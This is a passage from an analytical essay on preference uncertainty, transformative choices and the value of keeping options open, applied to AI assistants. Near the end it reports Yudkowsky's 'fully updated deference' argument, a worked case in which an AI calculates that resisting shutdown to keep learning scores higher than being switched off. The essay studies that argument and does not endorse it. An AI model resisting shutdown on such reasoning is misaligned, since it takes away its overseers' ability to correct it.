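None of this shows that people foresee their tastes correctly. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, test foresight by comparing the menus people choose with what they later pick from them. If adding salad makes a menu more valuable to someone, that person should sometimes order salad. Conversely, if they sometimes order salad, and not just to break a tie, adding it should have made the menu more valuable to them. Ahn and Sarver prove that when people meet both conditions,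 a single set of tastes, probabilities and utilities explains both stages of choice. The probabilities can then be inferred from how often people order each dish, without public information.

People who meet only the condition that valued options sometimes get chosen may be overlooking tastes they will have. People who meet only the converse condition may pay for options they never use, perhaps because they value freedom of choice for its own sake. Overlooked tastes are the greater worry for an assistant. If Alice has forgotten how much she likes the sea after a hard winter, she will see no reason to keep the seaside hotel, and an assistant that keeps only the options she asks for will release it. Records of her past bookings could expose the mistake, but Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that their method needs many observations. They also acknowledge that people learn from being surprised, so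 after one such surprise in June, Alice would probably keep the seaside hotel herself.

### What menu choices leave open

In Kreps's theorem, people act *as if* they were unsure of their future tastes, but they may really be unsure of something else. Alice might keep both hotels because she doesn't know what she will feel like doing. She might know she wants sunshine and be waiting for the weather forecast. Or she might have a vague sense that something could come up. The same formula covers all three cases, with s standing for a mood, the weather or some event she hasn't thought of.

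Dekel and colleagues were most interested in the last case, in which someone knows that one factor matters and that there are others, but can't say what the others are. They take no position on whether such a person really foresees the preferences that might result or only behaves that way. Nehring (1999) likewise reads uncertainty about future preferences as a sign that people expect contingencies they can't foresee. By contrast, Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, model an investor whose tastes never change and who is uncertain only about the outside world. They infer how people divide up the possibilities from how their choices change when news arrives, information that a single choice of menu does not contain.

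Whether the uncertainty is about Alice's mood or the weather affects how an assistant should resolve it, since the assistant can look up a weather forecast. It doesn't affect the calculation of whether to wait, which depends only on what Alice will know when she chooses.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula also describes someone who chooses for another person. Suppose that Alice knows whether she wants mountains or sea, but the assistant doesn't and can't ask. The assistant should then value each hotel at 5 and the pair at 10, as Alice did when she was the one in doubt. Its ranking of menus would meet all of Kreps's conditions, with s standing for the tastes Alice might already have. The theorem therefore can't show that the user's uncertainty, rather than the assistant's, justifies keeping options open. That conclusion needs the further premise that the two of them can talk before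 they decide.

### Delaying a purchase

In *Real Options and the WTP/WTA Disparity*, Zhao and Kling (1998) study someone who is unsure what a good is worth to her. In their example, a woman is thinking of buying a painting. A friend who deals in art can look at it in two weeks, and she will revise her opinion after hearing his. Buying now means giving up the chance to learn more first, so she will pay less today than she expects the painting to be worth.

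The effect can be large. Suppose the painting is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to her, and her friend's opinion will settle which. She can't return it, and waiting reduces the value of any deal by a tenth. Buying today at price p is worth 50 − p. Waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × (100 − p), because she will then buy only if it turns out to be worth 100. The two are equal when p is about 9, so she will pay no more than that today for a painting worth 50 on average. By the same reasoning, an owner with the same doubts would refuse to sell today for less than about 91.

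Zhao and Kling list the conditions for a gap between buying and selling prices. The person must be uncertain about the value, expect to learn more, be willing to wait, face a cost of reversing the trade, and have to decide now although they would rather not. They offer this as one explanation for why people in experiments demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it.

The experiments Zhao and Kling review fit their explanation but don't establish it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found no gap between selling and buying prices for tokens with a fixed cash value, but a persistent one for coffee mugs, whose value to the participants was less clear. Knetsch and Sinden found no significant gap when trading lunches with people on their way into a cafeteria, who had little reason to wait. However, the usual explanation for the mugs is that people value things more once they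 own them. In one comparison, owners asked a median of $7.12 for a mug and buyers offered $2.87, while people who could choose a mug or cash valued it at $3.12, as one would expect if ownership made the difference. Zhao and Kling reply that people who take the cash can still buy a mug later, which lowers the choosers' figure as well. They also say that nobody had yet tested their predictions directly.

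The woman in the painting example waits only because her friend can't come sooner. If he could come today, she should show him the painting and then decide. So even someone who is unsure what something is worth to them does not always have a reason to wait.

Brian Hill's *Confidence in preferences* proposes a different rule for delay. Under this rule, more important decisions require more confidence in the preferences behind them, and a person should defer a decision when they lack the confidence its importance requires. Many people approach marriage or emigration this way. But the rule recommends delay even when the person has no prospect of becoming more confident, and the economic argument doesn't support delay in that case.

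### When preferences change but nothing useful is learned

It is tempting to conclude that people should keep more in reserve whenever their preferences might change. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, show that this does not follow. They consider a society that is using up a resource it can't replace, such as oil, without knowing how much later generations will value it. At some unknown date, the value of consuming the resource will be multiplied by 1 + α, with probability q, or by 1 − β, with probability 1 − q. On average it will be multiplied by

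Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, the society should use the resource as if preferences would never change. In the version where the date is known, it should consume less at first if Γ is above 1 and more if Γ is below 1. A chance that later generations will care more therefore justifies conservation only if they would care more on average.

A simpler case shows why. Alice has 100 to spend on travel over two years, and her enjoyment each year is the square root of what she spends, multiplied by her enthusiasm. Next year her enthusiasm is equally likely to rise or fall by half. The average factor is 1, so she should spend 50 each year. If the chance of a rise were three quarters, the average factor would be 1.25, and she should spend about 39 this year and 61 next year. Finding out next year how enthusiastic she has become doesn't help her in either case, because she will spend whatever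 is left on travel anyway. The same is true of the oil, because a change that multiplies the value of all later consumption doesn't alter the best way to spread out what remains.

This explains why the result is compatible with Kreps's theorem. If Alice learns whether she wants mountains or sea, she acts on it, but if she learns only that she cares more or less about something she will use up anyway, she does nothing differently and the quasi-option value is zero.

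Beltratti and colleagues reach a less definite result for a resource that people value for its own sake as well as for its uses, such as a forest. The uncertainty is about how much later generations will value the standing forest, while the value of what they get by cutting it down stays the same. News about their preferences can therefore change how much they cut. The uncertainty may raise, lower or not change the amount preserved for good. It lowers that amount if the forest's value is unlikely enough to increase. Beltratti and colleagues add that their model covers discoveries about the world, such as an unexpected medical use for part of the environment.

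### Can people be unsure of their own preferences?

The idea that people don't know what they prefer can sound paradoxical. In ordinary decision theory, a person is uncertain about the world and uses their preferences to decide what to do. If Alice prefers the mountains, it is not obvious how she could fail to notice.

The paradox is much weaker for future preferences, and the economic argument requires only those. People have to forecast what they will want in June, and they can be wrong, as they can about the weather. One can also treat doubts about tastes as doubts about experience. Someone who has never eaten a mango and doesn't know whether they like it is missing a fact about what eating one would be like for them.

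In *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Schulz (2020) defends the stronger claim that people can be rationally uncertain about their present preferences. He argues that if someone's preference for one option over another slowly reverses, it will sometimes be rational for them to be unsure which they prefer. He also points out that many theorists link preferences to what a person would choose in various circumstances, and people can be unsure what they would choose.

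The argument from gradual change doesn't explain how Alice could be unsure whether a stay is worth −40 or 60 to her. A person whose preference is slowly reversing is nearly indifferent around the point of reversal, so a mistake there would matter little. The argument from hypothetical choices can account for doubts as large as Alice's, since people sometimes have no idea how they would react to a situation they have never been in.

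Schulz holds that uncertainty about preferences should count in a decision in the same way as uncertainty about facts. A person should work out the expected value of an action under each set of preferences they might have, then average the results, weighted by how probable each set is. Acting on the most likely preference is therefore not always best. In one of his cases, Katherine is unsure whether she wants another child. Even if she thinks it more likely that she does, not having one may be the better choice if that preference would be weak and the opposite preference strong.

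Averaging requires a common scale for the strength of different possible preferences, and some philosophers doubt that one exists. Schulz suggests that a person who wonders whether they want something a lot or a little is already using one scale for both possibilities. This seems right for Alice's two hotels, though perhaps less so for someone comparing life as a parent with life without children. Schulz leaves aside cases where a person's actions affect their preferences.

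Another view, which Schulz associates with Charles Taylor, is that emotions and related desires partly consist in how people interpret themselves. If that is true of Alice's wish for company, she may be partly deciding what she wants when she thinks about it, rather than finding out. To that extent, her values would be unformed, and Kreps's account of an existing taste that she has yet to discover would not fit her.

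### An assistant that knows everything Alice knows

Suppose Alice tells her assistant all she can about what she likes and how her spring is going, and it tells her all it knows about the town. They agree that the stay could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, because neither knows whether she will want company or rest. She will know before the deadline. The calculation is the same as for the original hotel, so the quasi-option value is 8 and the assistant should hold.

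The assistant knows everything Alice knows, so asking her again would not help. Its own uncertainty therefore can't be the reason for holding.

In most real cases, the user knows some, but not all, of what the assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant starts with the range from −40 to 60, but Alice can tell it that the true range is −20 to 40. The average is still 10, so booking now is still worth 15. Holding is now worth only 13.3, because there is a two-thirds chance that she will want to go, with an average benefit of 20 if she does. The quasi-option value has fallen from 8 to 3.3, so the assistant should book. If it had not asked, it would have treated everything it didn't know as something Alice had yet to learn, and would have given up the discount for an option worth less.

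On this view, the assistant should calculate the value of waiting from what it and the user know once they have told each other what they can. The view's weak point is its assumption that they can do this easily and soon. People can't list everything they know about themselves, and sometimes they can't be reached at all, like Alice in Shah's pie example. A defender of the view can say that the robot in that example is waiting to pool information with Alice, but must then accept that until she returns, the robot's ignorance is reason enough to wait.

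## The view that unformed values give a different reason

On both views so far, there is an answer to what Alice wants, and somebody knows it already or will learn it in time. But some choices have no such answer yet. Someone who has a child, emigrates or trains as a doctor may come to care about different things, partly because of that choice. If they haven't yet formed the values that would settle the choice, the value of learning what they want can't be the whole reason for keeping their options open.

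Philosophers who write about these choices mostly ask how anyone could make them rationally. They say less about whether to postpone them, but their arguments are relevant to that question.

### Learning and transformation

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* describes decisions that a person knows are irreversible and likely to transform their beliefs and desires. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person choosing between becoming a concert pianist and a physicist.

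She distinguishes these changes from ordinary learning. When people learn something, one can in principle work out their new beliefs from their old ones and the new evidence. Traeger's calculation depends on this, because the decision maker lists in advance what they might find out and what they would then do. After a decision of Ullmann-Margalit's kind, a person may sort and weigh their experience differently, and nobody can derive the new outlook from the old. The person knows that they will judge their life by a different standard, but not what it will be.

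This probably overstates how little people can foresee. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) considers adopting a child. He currently prefers a life with time for his friends and the evening club he helps run, but he expects that as a parent he would rather spend most of that time on his child. He can predict this change fairly well and still not know which preferences to act on, so the difficulty doesn't depend on ignorance of the future.

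Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, distinguishes two effects a major experience can have. It can teach people what something is like, which no description could have taught them, and it can change what they care about most. Her main example is an offer to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but the bite may have changed their desires, and you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one.

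Only the change in what people care about involves unformed values. A childless person who can't imagine parenthood is uncertain about themselves, because they don't know what being a parent would be like for them. They won't find out by remaining childless for another year.

Smaller decisions can also lack an answer. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines someone choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside. They care about space, commuting and nature, but may not have settled how much of one they would give up for another. Thoma grants that rationality requires them to form definite preferences. But neither rationality nor their existing desires determines which preferences to form, and until they form them, it may be indeterminate which flat serves them better. She is criticising economists who look for consistent preferences behind inconsistent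 choices, but an assistant that tried to infer this person's exact trade-off between space and commuting would also be estimating a number that doesn't exist. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask more generally whether people facing transformative choices have any preferences to base a decision on.

### Settling a choice by commitment

Ruth Chang's account of hard choices suggests how people can decide when there is no answer to discover. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) applies it to someone choosing between becoming a physician and a philosopher. Medicine serves other people, while philosophy pursues truth. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, and it need not. Chang calls such options "on a par".

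In her view, a person can settle the choice by committing to one option. They put their will behind some feature of it, such as taking responsibility for other people's health, and this gives them a new reason to choose it. Or they can drift, taking one option without endorsing anything about it.

On this account, the user doesn't need to wait for more information and could commit now. Parity therefore gives an assistant a reason to leave the choice to the user, but doesn't in itself give the user a reason to postpone it. Keeping both careers available is useful only until the user is ready to commit, and an assistant that kept doing so after that would hinder them.

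### When the later self both chooses and judges

In Kreps's formula, the later self both chooses from the menu and judges how good the choice was. This is unproblematic when the later self only knows more than the earlier self, but disputable when the later self wants different things.

Suppose a student now values a career in medicine at 10 and one in music at 4. There is an even chance that these values will swap within a year, whatever she does. She can commit to medicine now, or keep both careers open and choose in a year according to the values she has then.

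| What she does | Judged by her later values | Judged by her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both open | 10 | 7 |
| Commits to medicine now | 7 | 10 |
| Commits to music now | 7 | 4 |

If she keeps both careers open, she will end up in whichever one she values at 10 by then. By her present values, however, she has an even chance of ending up in music, which she now values at 4, so the average value is 7. Committing to medicine guarantees her a career she now values at 10, but she has an even chance of later valuing it at 4.

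The quasi-option value is 10 − 7 = 3 by the student's later values and 7 − 10 = −3 by her present ones. In Traeger's model the quasi-option value is never negative, because learning leaves the original choice available. The student could still choose medicine later too, but she won't want to if her values have swapped.

The sign doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the later values are the standard, keeping both careers open is never worse than committing, apart from what is lost by delaying. If the present values are the standard and the change brings no new information, keeping both open is never better, because the later self can at best choose what the present self would have chosen anyway.

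The student expects to change her mind without having been mistaken, so she does not regard the coming change as learning. She values medicine at 10 today while knowing that she may later value it at 4. If she were merely unsure how much she would like each career, with an even chance of 10 or 4 for each, she would value both at 7 today. She would also accept next year's figures as corrections of today's, and she would have no reason to give weight to the right-hand column of the table.

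### Making the later self the judge

The simplest reply is to keep the formula but use the values the student will have later. She will have to live the life she chooses, and if she has come to love music, it will be little comfort that she once preferred medicine. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a case where using only present values gives a silly result. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety for an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then.

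Some economists and philosophers would say that Erik's basic preferences never change, because he wants physical pleasure at every age and only its source changes. If the student has such a constant preference, perhaps for absorbing work, then she is only waiting to learn which career will satisfy it, and Kreps's formula applies as before. Pettigrew doubts that this explanation extends to becoming a parent, because it is hard to say what the unchanging preference would be. The same doubt applies to a student who cares about the sick for their own sake and may stop caring.

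The later self is also an unreliable judge when the choice produces the values it judges by. Pettigrew's Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. People's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she would probably come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Suppose that the student is like this, and will assign a value of 10 to whichever career she enters and 4 to the other. Medicine and music would then each be worth 10 by the values she would have after choosing it. Waiting would gain her nothing, so if it has any drawback, she should pick one at random today, which few people would accept as advice about a career.

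In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and her later self will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and her later self will wish she had.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self disapproved of the person he would become, while his later self approved, and Ullmann-Margalit asks who is entitled to say whether he chose rightly. His happiness is some reason to think he did, but it can't settle the matter, because it came with the change he was worried about. The difficulty is worse when somebody else causes the change. Pettigrew, writing about nudges, discusses Paul and Sunstein's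 (2019) concern that people may approve of having been steered only because the steering changed their values.

### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times. The self who has to decide should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities, including those of past selves and of the future selves that the choice would bring about.

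Ignoring past selves, let w be the weight on the student's later values and 1 − w the weight on her present ones. Keeping both careers open is then worth

10w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + 3w,

and committing to medicine is worth

7w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 3w.

Keeping both open is better when w is above one half. If waiting a year makes her worse off by 1, w has to be above two thirds. If the chance of a swap is q instead of one half, the advantage of keeping both open is 6q(2w − 1). A greater chance of change makes the decision matter more, but doesn't change which course is better. An assistant therefore can't decide whether to keep music open for her from a forecast of how likely she is to change alone. It would also need to know how much her later values count.

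In these sums, the later student chooses purely by her new values. If she also gave her earlier self a weight of 1 − w, she would switch to music only when w was above one half. With a lower w she would stay in medicine, and keeping both options open would only have delayed her. The chooser and the judge would agree again, so the quasi-option value could not be negative. But people probably do not defer to their former selves in this way. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but has now lost all interest in music and taken up particle physics instead. When old friends invite her to join a band, it is not obvious that her past desire should count at all.

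The main difficulty is setting the weights. People readily give little weight to some later preferences. In Pettigrew's example of temptation, he wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he has logged on he will want thirty, and he can install an app that logs him off after five. Hardly anyone would say that he should keep the longer session available out of respect for his later self, since that self lasts for half an hour and he will regret its choice. The weights are harder to set when the change is lasting, such as becoming a parent.

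The method also needs a common scale for the different selves. If the later student felt everything twice as strongly, so that the careers were worth 20 and 8 to her, a weight above one third would be enough to favour keeping both open. Ordinary utility theory gives no way to tell whether she feels things twice as strongly or merely uses bigger numbers.

An alternative is to ask which preferences the student would prefer to have. Pettigrew's Giang takes everything seriously and would like to be a little more frivolous, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who balances the two better. A student who wished she cared more about music would have a similar reason to keep music open as an option, even by her present standards. This approach works well for people who already favour the change, as Giang does. For others it tends to postpone the problem, because preferences about preferences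 often change too, as they did for the boring father, who had come to approve of being boring.

### Changing by degrees

Ullmann-Margalit suggests that it is reasonable, where possible, to break a transforming decision into smaller steps that a person can reverse. A couple might live together before marrying. Someone offered a professorship abroad might teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and only then decide.

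This is more practical advice for an assistant than keeping every option open indefinitely. The student could work in a hospital over the summer while keeping her place in an orchestra. But a series of small steps can also lead people into a life they never chose, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. She cites psychologists who found that people sometimes become locked into careers and marriages this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes a similar point about love, which can transform people gradually even though no single smile or coffee does. An assistant that checks only whether the next step is reversible could miss this drift, and would do better to point out occasionally where the steps are leading.

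In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire values gradually and on purpose, rather than in a single leap from one set of values to another. Someone may take a class in classical music because they suspect the music has something worth loving that they can't yet hear. They act on a partial grasp of a value and expect to understand it better later. Callard regards this as a kind of learning, so she would deny that people with unformed values have nothing to learn.

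However, aspiration is learning by effort. The student will not come to understand music by leaving her violin in its case for a year while the conservatoire holds her place. She may need to practise for several hours a day and give up other things. Callard's account therefore supports protecting what a person is working towards more than keeping as many options open as possible. It is less helpful for someone who aspires to nothing in particular.

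### The right to an open future

None of these replies explains why it would be wrong for somebody else to close the student's options, even if they chose well for her. Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* offers an explanation for children. Feinberg argued that some rights belong to people who can't exercise them yet, and that adults hold these rights in trust. A baby can't walk down the street, but an adult who injured its legs would already be violating its later right to do so. Similarly, parents can violate a child's right to choose a way of life by closing off the alternatives before the child is old enough to consider them. Feinberg discussed American court cases in which Amish parents wanted to take their children out of school early.

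This argument doesn't depend on the value of learning. It would apply even if everyone knew that the child would be equally content with any life the parents picked. It also doesn't require choosing between the two columns of the student's table, because it concerns who may decide, not how good the result will be.

Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every future open. Children who spend their afternoons at the piano can't spend them at gymnastics, and those who try a little of everything may miss what only early and deep involvement can give. A defender can make the weaker claim that parents should keep a reasonable range of lives open, but must then say which lives matter, and people who disagree about how to live will also disagree about that.

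Feinberg himself saw another problem, which is that the adult whose choice the parents are protecting will have values the parents helped to form. He answered that children increasingly shape themselves as they grow, so parents can follow a child's emerging interests without dictating them or pretending to have no influence. This is plausible for a child who is already drawn to music, but less helpful when the parents' earliest choices decide which interests emerge.

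A further difficulty in applying the argument to an assistant is that most users are adults, who are entitled to limit their own future options. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity after he retires, although he expects that by then he would rather leave the money to his children. An assistant that protected the older Fernando by refusing to submit the form would be treating him like a child. It could reasonably check that he knew the agreement was final.

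A narrower version of the argument applies to adults. An assistant should not give up an important option on a user's behalf when the user hasn't decided to. If the student's assistant noticed that she preferred medicine and let her conservatoire offer lapse to save the deposit, she could fairly complain even if her preference never changed because, on this view, she has lost a decision that was hers to make. The argument leaves open how large a deposit would be too much to pay, and an assistant that asked about every minor option would soon become a nuisance.

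### What an assistant can contribute

Villiger asks how far AI can help with such choices, generously assuming that it draws correct conclusions whenever the data exist. When options are on a par, talking with a language model may prompt the would-be physician to find a reason of their own, or they may adopt one from its replies. Villiger holds that the reason becomes theirs if they recognise and endorse it, but that simply doing what the model recommends wouldn't count as commitment.

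He also identifies a practical problem for assistants that infer preferences from behaviour. Someone who commits to tennis over football when the two are on a par will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. Someone who drifts may switch between the two, just like someone who is indifferent. An assistant can't tell these cases apart from the choices alone, so it may treat an open question as settled. Villiger sketches a partial remedy in which the assistant flags options as possibly on a par when the values involved differ in kind, neither outweighs the other, and several explanations fit the person's behaviour equally well.

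Villiger is more pessimistic about transformative choices. To use other people's experience of parenthood, an assistant would have to convert their utilities to the user's scale. That requires at least two known points that the scales share, and these don't seem to exist. Some bioethicists have proposed a personalised predictor that would estimate what a patient would want from their emails and posts. Villiger objects that it would still generalise from other people, for example by assuming that those who watch more videos of babies get more out of parenthood. If it generalised only from the person's own past, it would have no data about anything comparable.

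This objection seems to overstate the case against using such predictions. Villiger accepts that a person deciding whether to try shellfish should consider that roughly 3 per cent of people are allergic, which is also a generalisation from others. Forecasts of how people will feel are harder to make and interpret, but they can still be evidence. His better argument is that even a perfect forecast of the student's later values would leave open how much weight she should give them, which more data cannot settle.

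In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) address a related problem within assistance games. Developers often train AI systems by showing people two answers and making them pick one, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look less than fully rational to the assistant.

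As in Alice's hotel example, an assistant has less reason to defer to someone whose answers look unreliable, so an assistant that mistook incomparability for error could override people on questions that only they can settle. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should stop assuming the human can rank every pair of options.

One way to do so, which Thoma mentions, is to represent a person by a family of utility functions instead of a single one. Suppose the student has formed no view between medicine and music. The assistant could use one function that assigns medicine 10 and music 4, and another that assigns medicine 4 and music 10. If a career in law scores 3 on both, the assistant can safely rule out law, but it has no basis for dropping medicine or music. This is clearly better than forcing her into a single ranking. But the assistant still can't work out how long to hold the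 two places or how much to give up for them, since the functions differ on that too.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that preferences are a poor target for AI systems, because people build them out of values that may be incommensurable and a single utility function leaves out much of what those values mean. It proposes instead that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on. Human advisers already follow such norms. A good careers adviser tells the student when the conservatoire's deadline is and doesn't decline the place for her. The adviser doesn't first have to calculate whose values should count. Norms like these can guide an assistant when there is no preference to infer, but people would still have to agree on them, including how much an assistant may spend to keep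 a choice open.

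## Whether asking or predicting can replace waiting

The views first disagree about an ordinary situation in which the assistant doesn't know whether Alice will want the hotel, and Alice is answering her messages. If she knows what the stay is worth to her, asking is worth 21.1 on average, compared with 18 for holding the reservation and 15 for booking without asking.

If Alice doesn't know either, booking is still worth 15 after the assistant asks, and holding is still worth 18 as long as she finds out before the deadline. A free question therefore removes the reason to wait only if Alice already knows the answer.

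### What is left after talking

Most users know only part of what the assistant lacks. Traeger's definition of quasi-option value also covers these mixed cases, once we separate what the assistant can learn by asking from what it can learn only by waiting.

Let B be the benefit of the stay at the normal rate. Let A be what the assistant knows at the start, P the pooled information, and L everything the two of them will know just before the deadline if they wait. P includes A, and L includes P. Whoever has to confirm or cancel the room will confirm if the expected benefit is positive, so with information I the choice is worth the larger of E[B | I] and 0. Write W(I) for the average of that figure over everything I might turn out to contain. Then

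W(L) − W(A) = [W(P) − W(A)] + [W(L) − W(P)].

The left-hand side is the quasi-option value the assistant would calculate without talking to Alice. The first bracket is the value of talking to her. The second is the average quasi-option value that remains afterwards, and only this part requires waiting. Neither bracket can be negative, because free information never lowers the value of a choice made with it.

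For the original hotel, the left-hand side is 8. Talking supplies all 8 if Alice knows what she wants, and waiting does if she knows nothing more than the assistant. Suppose instead that she doesn't know exactly what the stay is worth to her but knows whether an old friend will be in town, while the assistant thinks there is an even chance of it. The stay is worth between 10 and 60 to her if the friend is there, and between −40 and 10 if not. Talking then supplies 7.5 of the 8. If the friend will be there, the assistant should book at once, which is worth 40. If not, it should hold the room, which is worth 1. Asking first is worth 20.5 on average, compared with 18 for holding the room without asking.

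Waiting is therefore justified when Alice and the assistant, after pooling what they know, are still uncertain about something they will learn before the later choice and that could change it. This supports the economists' side of the argument, except that the remaining uncertainty need not be about Alice. The two of them might be waiting for news of a rail strike. Alice's own ignorance isn't enough to justify waiting, since the assistant may be able to fix it by telling her that the walking trails are closed in June.

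The derivation assumes that talking changes what Alice and the assistant know but not what Alice wants. It also doesn't settle who should make the final choice, because an assistant that has all the pooled information and shares Alice's payoff would do equally well by choosing for her.

### When talking is slow, costly or unreliable

The assistant's own uncertainty remains only where something stops it and the user from pooling what they know. The simplest obstacle is distance, as with the pie and the trek. Another is that questions take up people's time. Asking Alice beats holding the room by 3.1, so if holding spared her the trouble of answering, a question that caused her more than 3.1 of trouble would not be worth asking. Holding usually doesn't spare her that trouble, because somebody still has to tell the assistant whether to confirm or cancel.

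People also ignore questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from the film site MovieLens, which asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members left 98.8 per cent of 3.0 million prompts unanswered. A message about a hotel bill would presumably get a higher response rate, but an assistant can't assume that every question will get a reply.

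Alice may also give the wrong answer. If she does so with probability ε and the assistant acts on what she says, asking is worth about 21.1 − 27.3ε. Holding the room is better once ε exceeds about 11 per cent, as long as she would answer correctly at the deadline. If the assistant reaches her between two meetings, when she may be more likely to make a mistake, it may therefore have a reason to hold the room even though she knows what she wants.

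Two 2026 papers examine how much an assistant can learn from a single response. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an optimistic result. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the first shape must place their block at the side, but someone who wants the second could start with either position.

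Suppose a robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone. If it gives the first shape a probability b and sees the person place a block to the side, that probability rises to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.2 rises only to a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this, because placing their block on top would only confirm the robot's mistake.

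A robot does much better if it expects the person to consider its reaction when choosing moves. It can then infer that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The paper proves that one move is enough to reveal the goal to such a robot when each goal has a distinct signal, the person loses nothing by signalling, and the person is close to perfectly rational. In such games, an assistant's ignorance of the goal would justify waiting for only one move.

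The drawback is that people don't always mean to signal. A builder who wanted the second shape but casually started at the side would lead this robot to infer the wrong goal. The paper acknowledges earlier criticism of this kind and replies that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. That is a good reply when the next move can correct the error, but it is less reassuring when the robot has glued the block down.

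Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider people who know what they want but can't always judge what the assistant offers. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of their code because it would take too long to check, and accept a small patch that improves it less. In their model, a person is more likely than not to accept a proposal if

gain in value > ρ × g(d),

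where d is the distance of the proposal from the present state, g grows with distance, and ρ is how hard this person finds evaluation. In their main test g is the square of d. With ρ at 0.3, a proposal two steps away has to offer a gain of more than 1.2, and one four steps away a gain of more than 4.8.

A refusal is then ambiguous. If Alice turns down a ten-day itinerary, she may dislike it or may not have read it. Zhu and colleagues prove that a person will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about that person's limits, so an assistant that seeks only acceptance learns less than it could.

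They tested this on simulated users. In one task, the assistant could make up to five proposals to guide a user along a branching path to the user's preferred end. When evaluation was hard, a planner that anticipated what it would learn from each response succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs. A planner that also modelled the individual user but looked only for the best next proposal succeeded in 21.5 per cent. When evaluation was easy, planning ahead gave no advantage.

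In a second task with two proposals, the assistant could pursue one of two goals directly or first suggest a small step towards one of them to see how the user reacted. The planner always took the small step and succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time. A version that planned equally far ahead but didn't account for learning from the reaction pursued a goal directly and succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time. No people took part, so the figures describe the model's behaviour, not how often users are in this position. But they suggest that an assistant should ask Alice whether she prefers mountains or sea before it sends her an itinerary.

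### Fully updated deference

An assistant will eventually run out of information it can collect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, based an objection to Russell's approach on this. The objection appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry from about 2017 on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment. In its example, an AI is unsure which of three objectives is right and believes that humans know. It starts to pursue the first. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it infers that the first was wrong and that the second or third must be right.

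Suppose the AI could score 10 by pursuing the right objective, 4 by a compromise between the two remaining objectives, and 7 by letting itself be switched off and leaving the humans to pursue the right one. If it must choose between the compromise and being switched off, it should let the humans switch it off. But it may also be able to stay on, study the humans until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue it. If the delay lowers its score by less than 3, this beats being switched off. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

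Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their off-switch game, where the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. Designing an AI to believe it can't learn from watching people would not help. It would then learn nothing from their reaching for the switch either. As Russell noted, uncertainty that nothing can resolve averages out, so the AI would have no reason to defer to them.

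Defenders of assistance games reply that the AI may be right to carry on. If its initial beliefs gave some probability to what people really want, and it has learned correctly from the evidence, then its final estimate is good, and people benefit by their own standards if it continues. It would resist being switched off, but it would be pursuing the right goal. In the defenders' view, the danger comes from bad initial beliefs or bad reasoning, and deference is a side issue.

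The reply is sound, but critics wanted deference as a safeguard for when the initial beliefs are bad. They doubt that anyone can write down initial beliefs that would let a machine learn human values correctly, even with unlimited data, partly because people act on their values so imperfectly. If they are right, an AI that starts out uncertain will end up confident and wrong, and its earlier uncertainty will not have made it any easier to correct. Optimists answer that this end point may be far off, and that research on human error might keep pace with AI in the meantime. The two sides largely agree that uncertainty supports deference only while the machine has something left to learn, but they disagree about how good its beliefs will be when it has finished learning.

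If Alice won't know until June whether she wants company or rest, even an assistant that had read every message she ever sent would have a reason to hold the room, because studying her in March can't reveal what hasn't happened yet. But this argument only supports keeping the room available. It doesn't show that Alice should make the decision. If the assistant could infer her mood from her messages in June, it could confirm or cancel without consulting her and do just as well by this calculation.

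### Forecasting Alice's tastes

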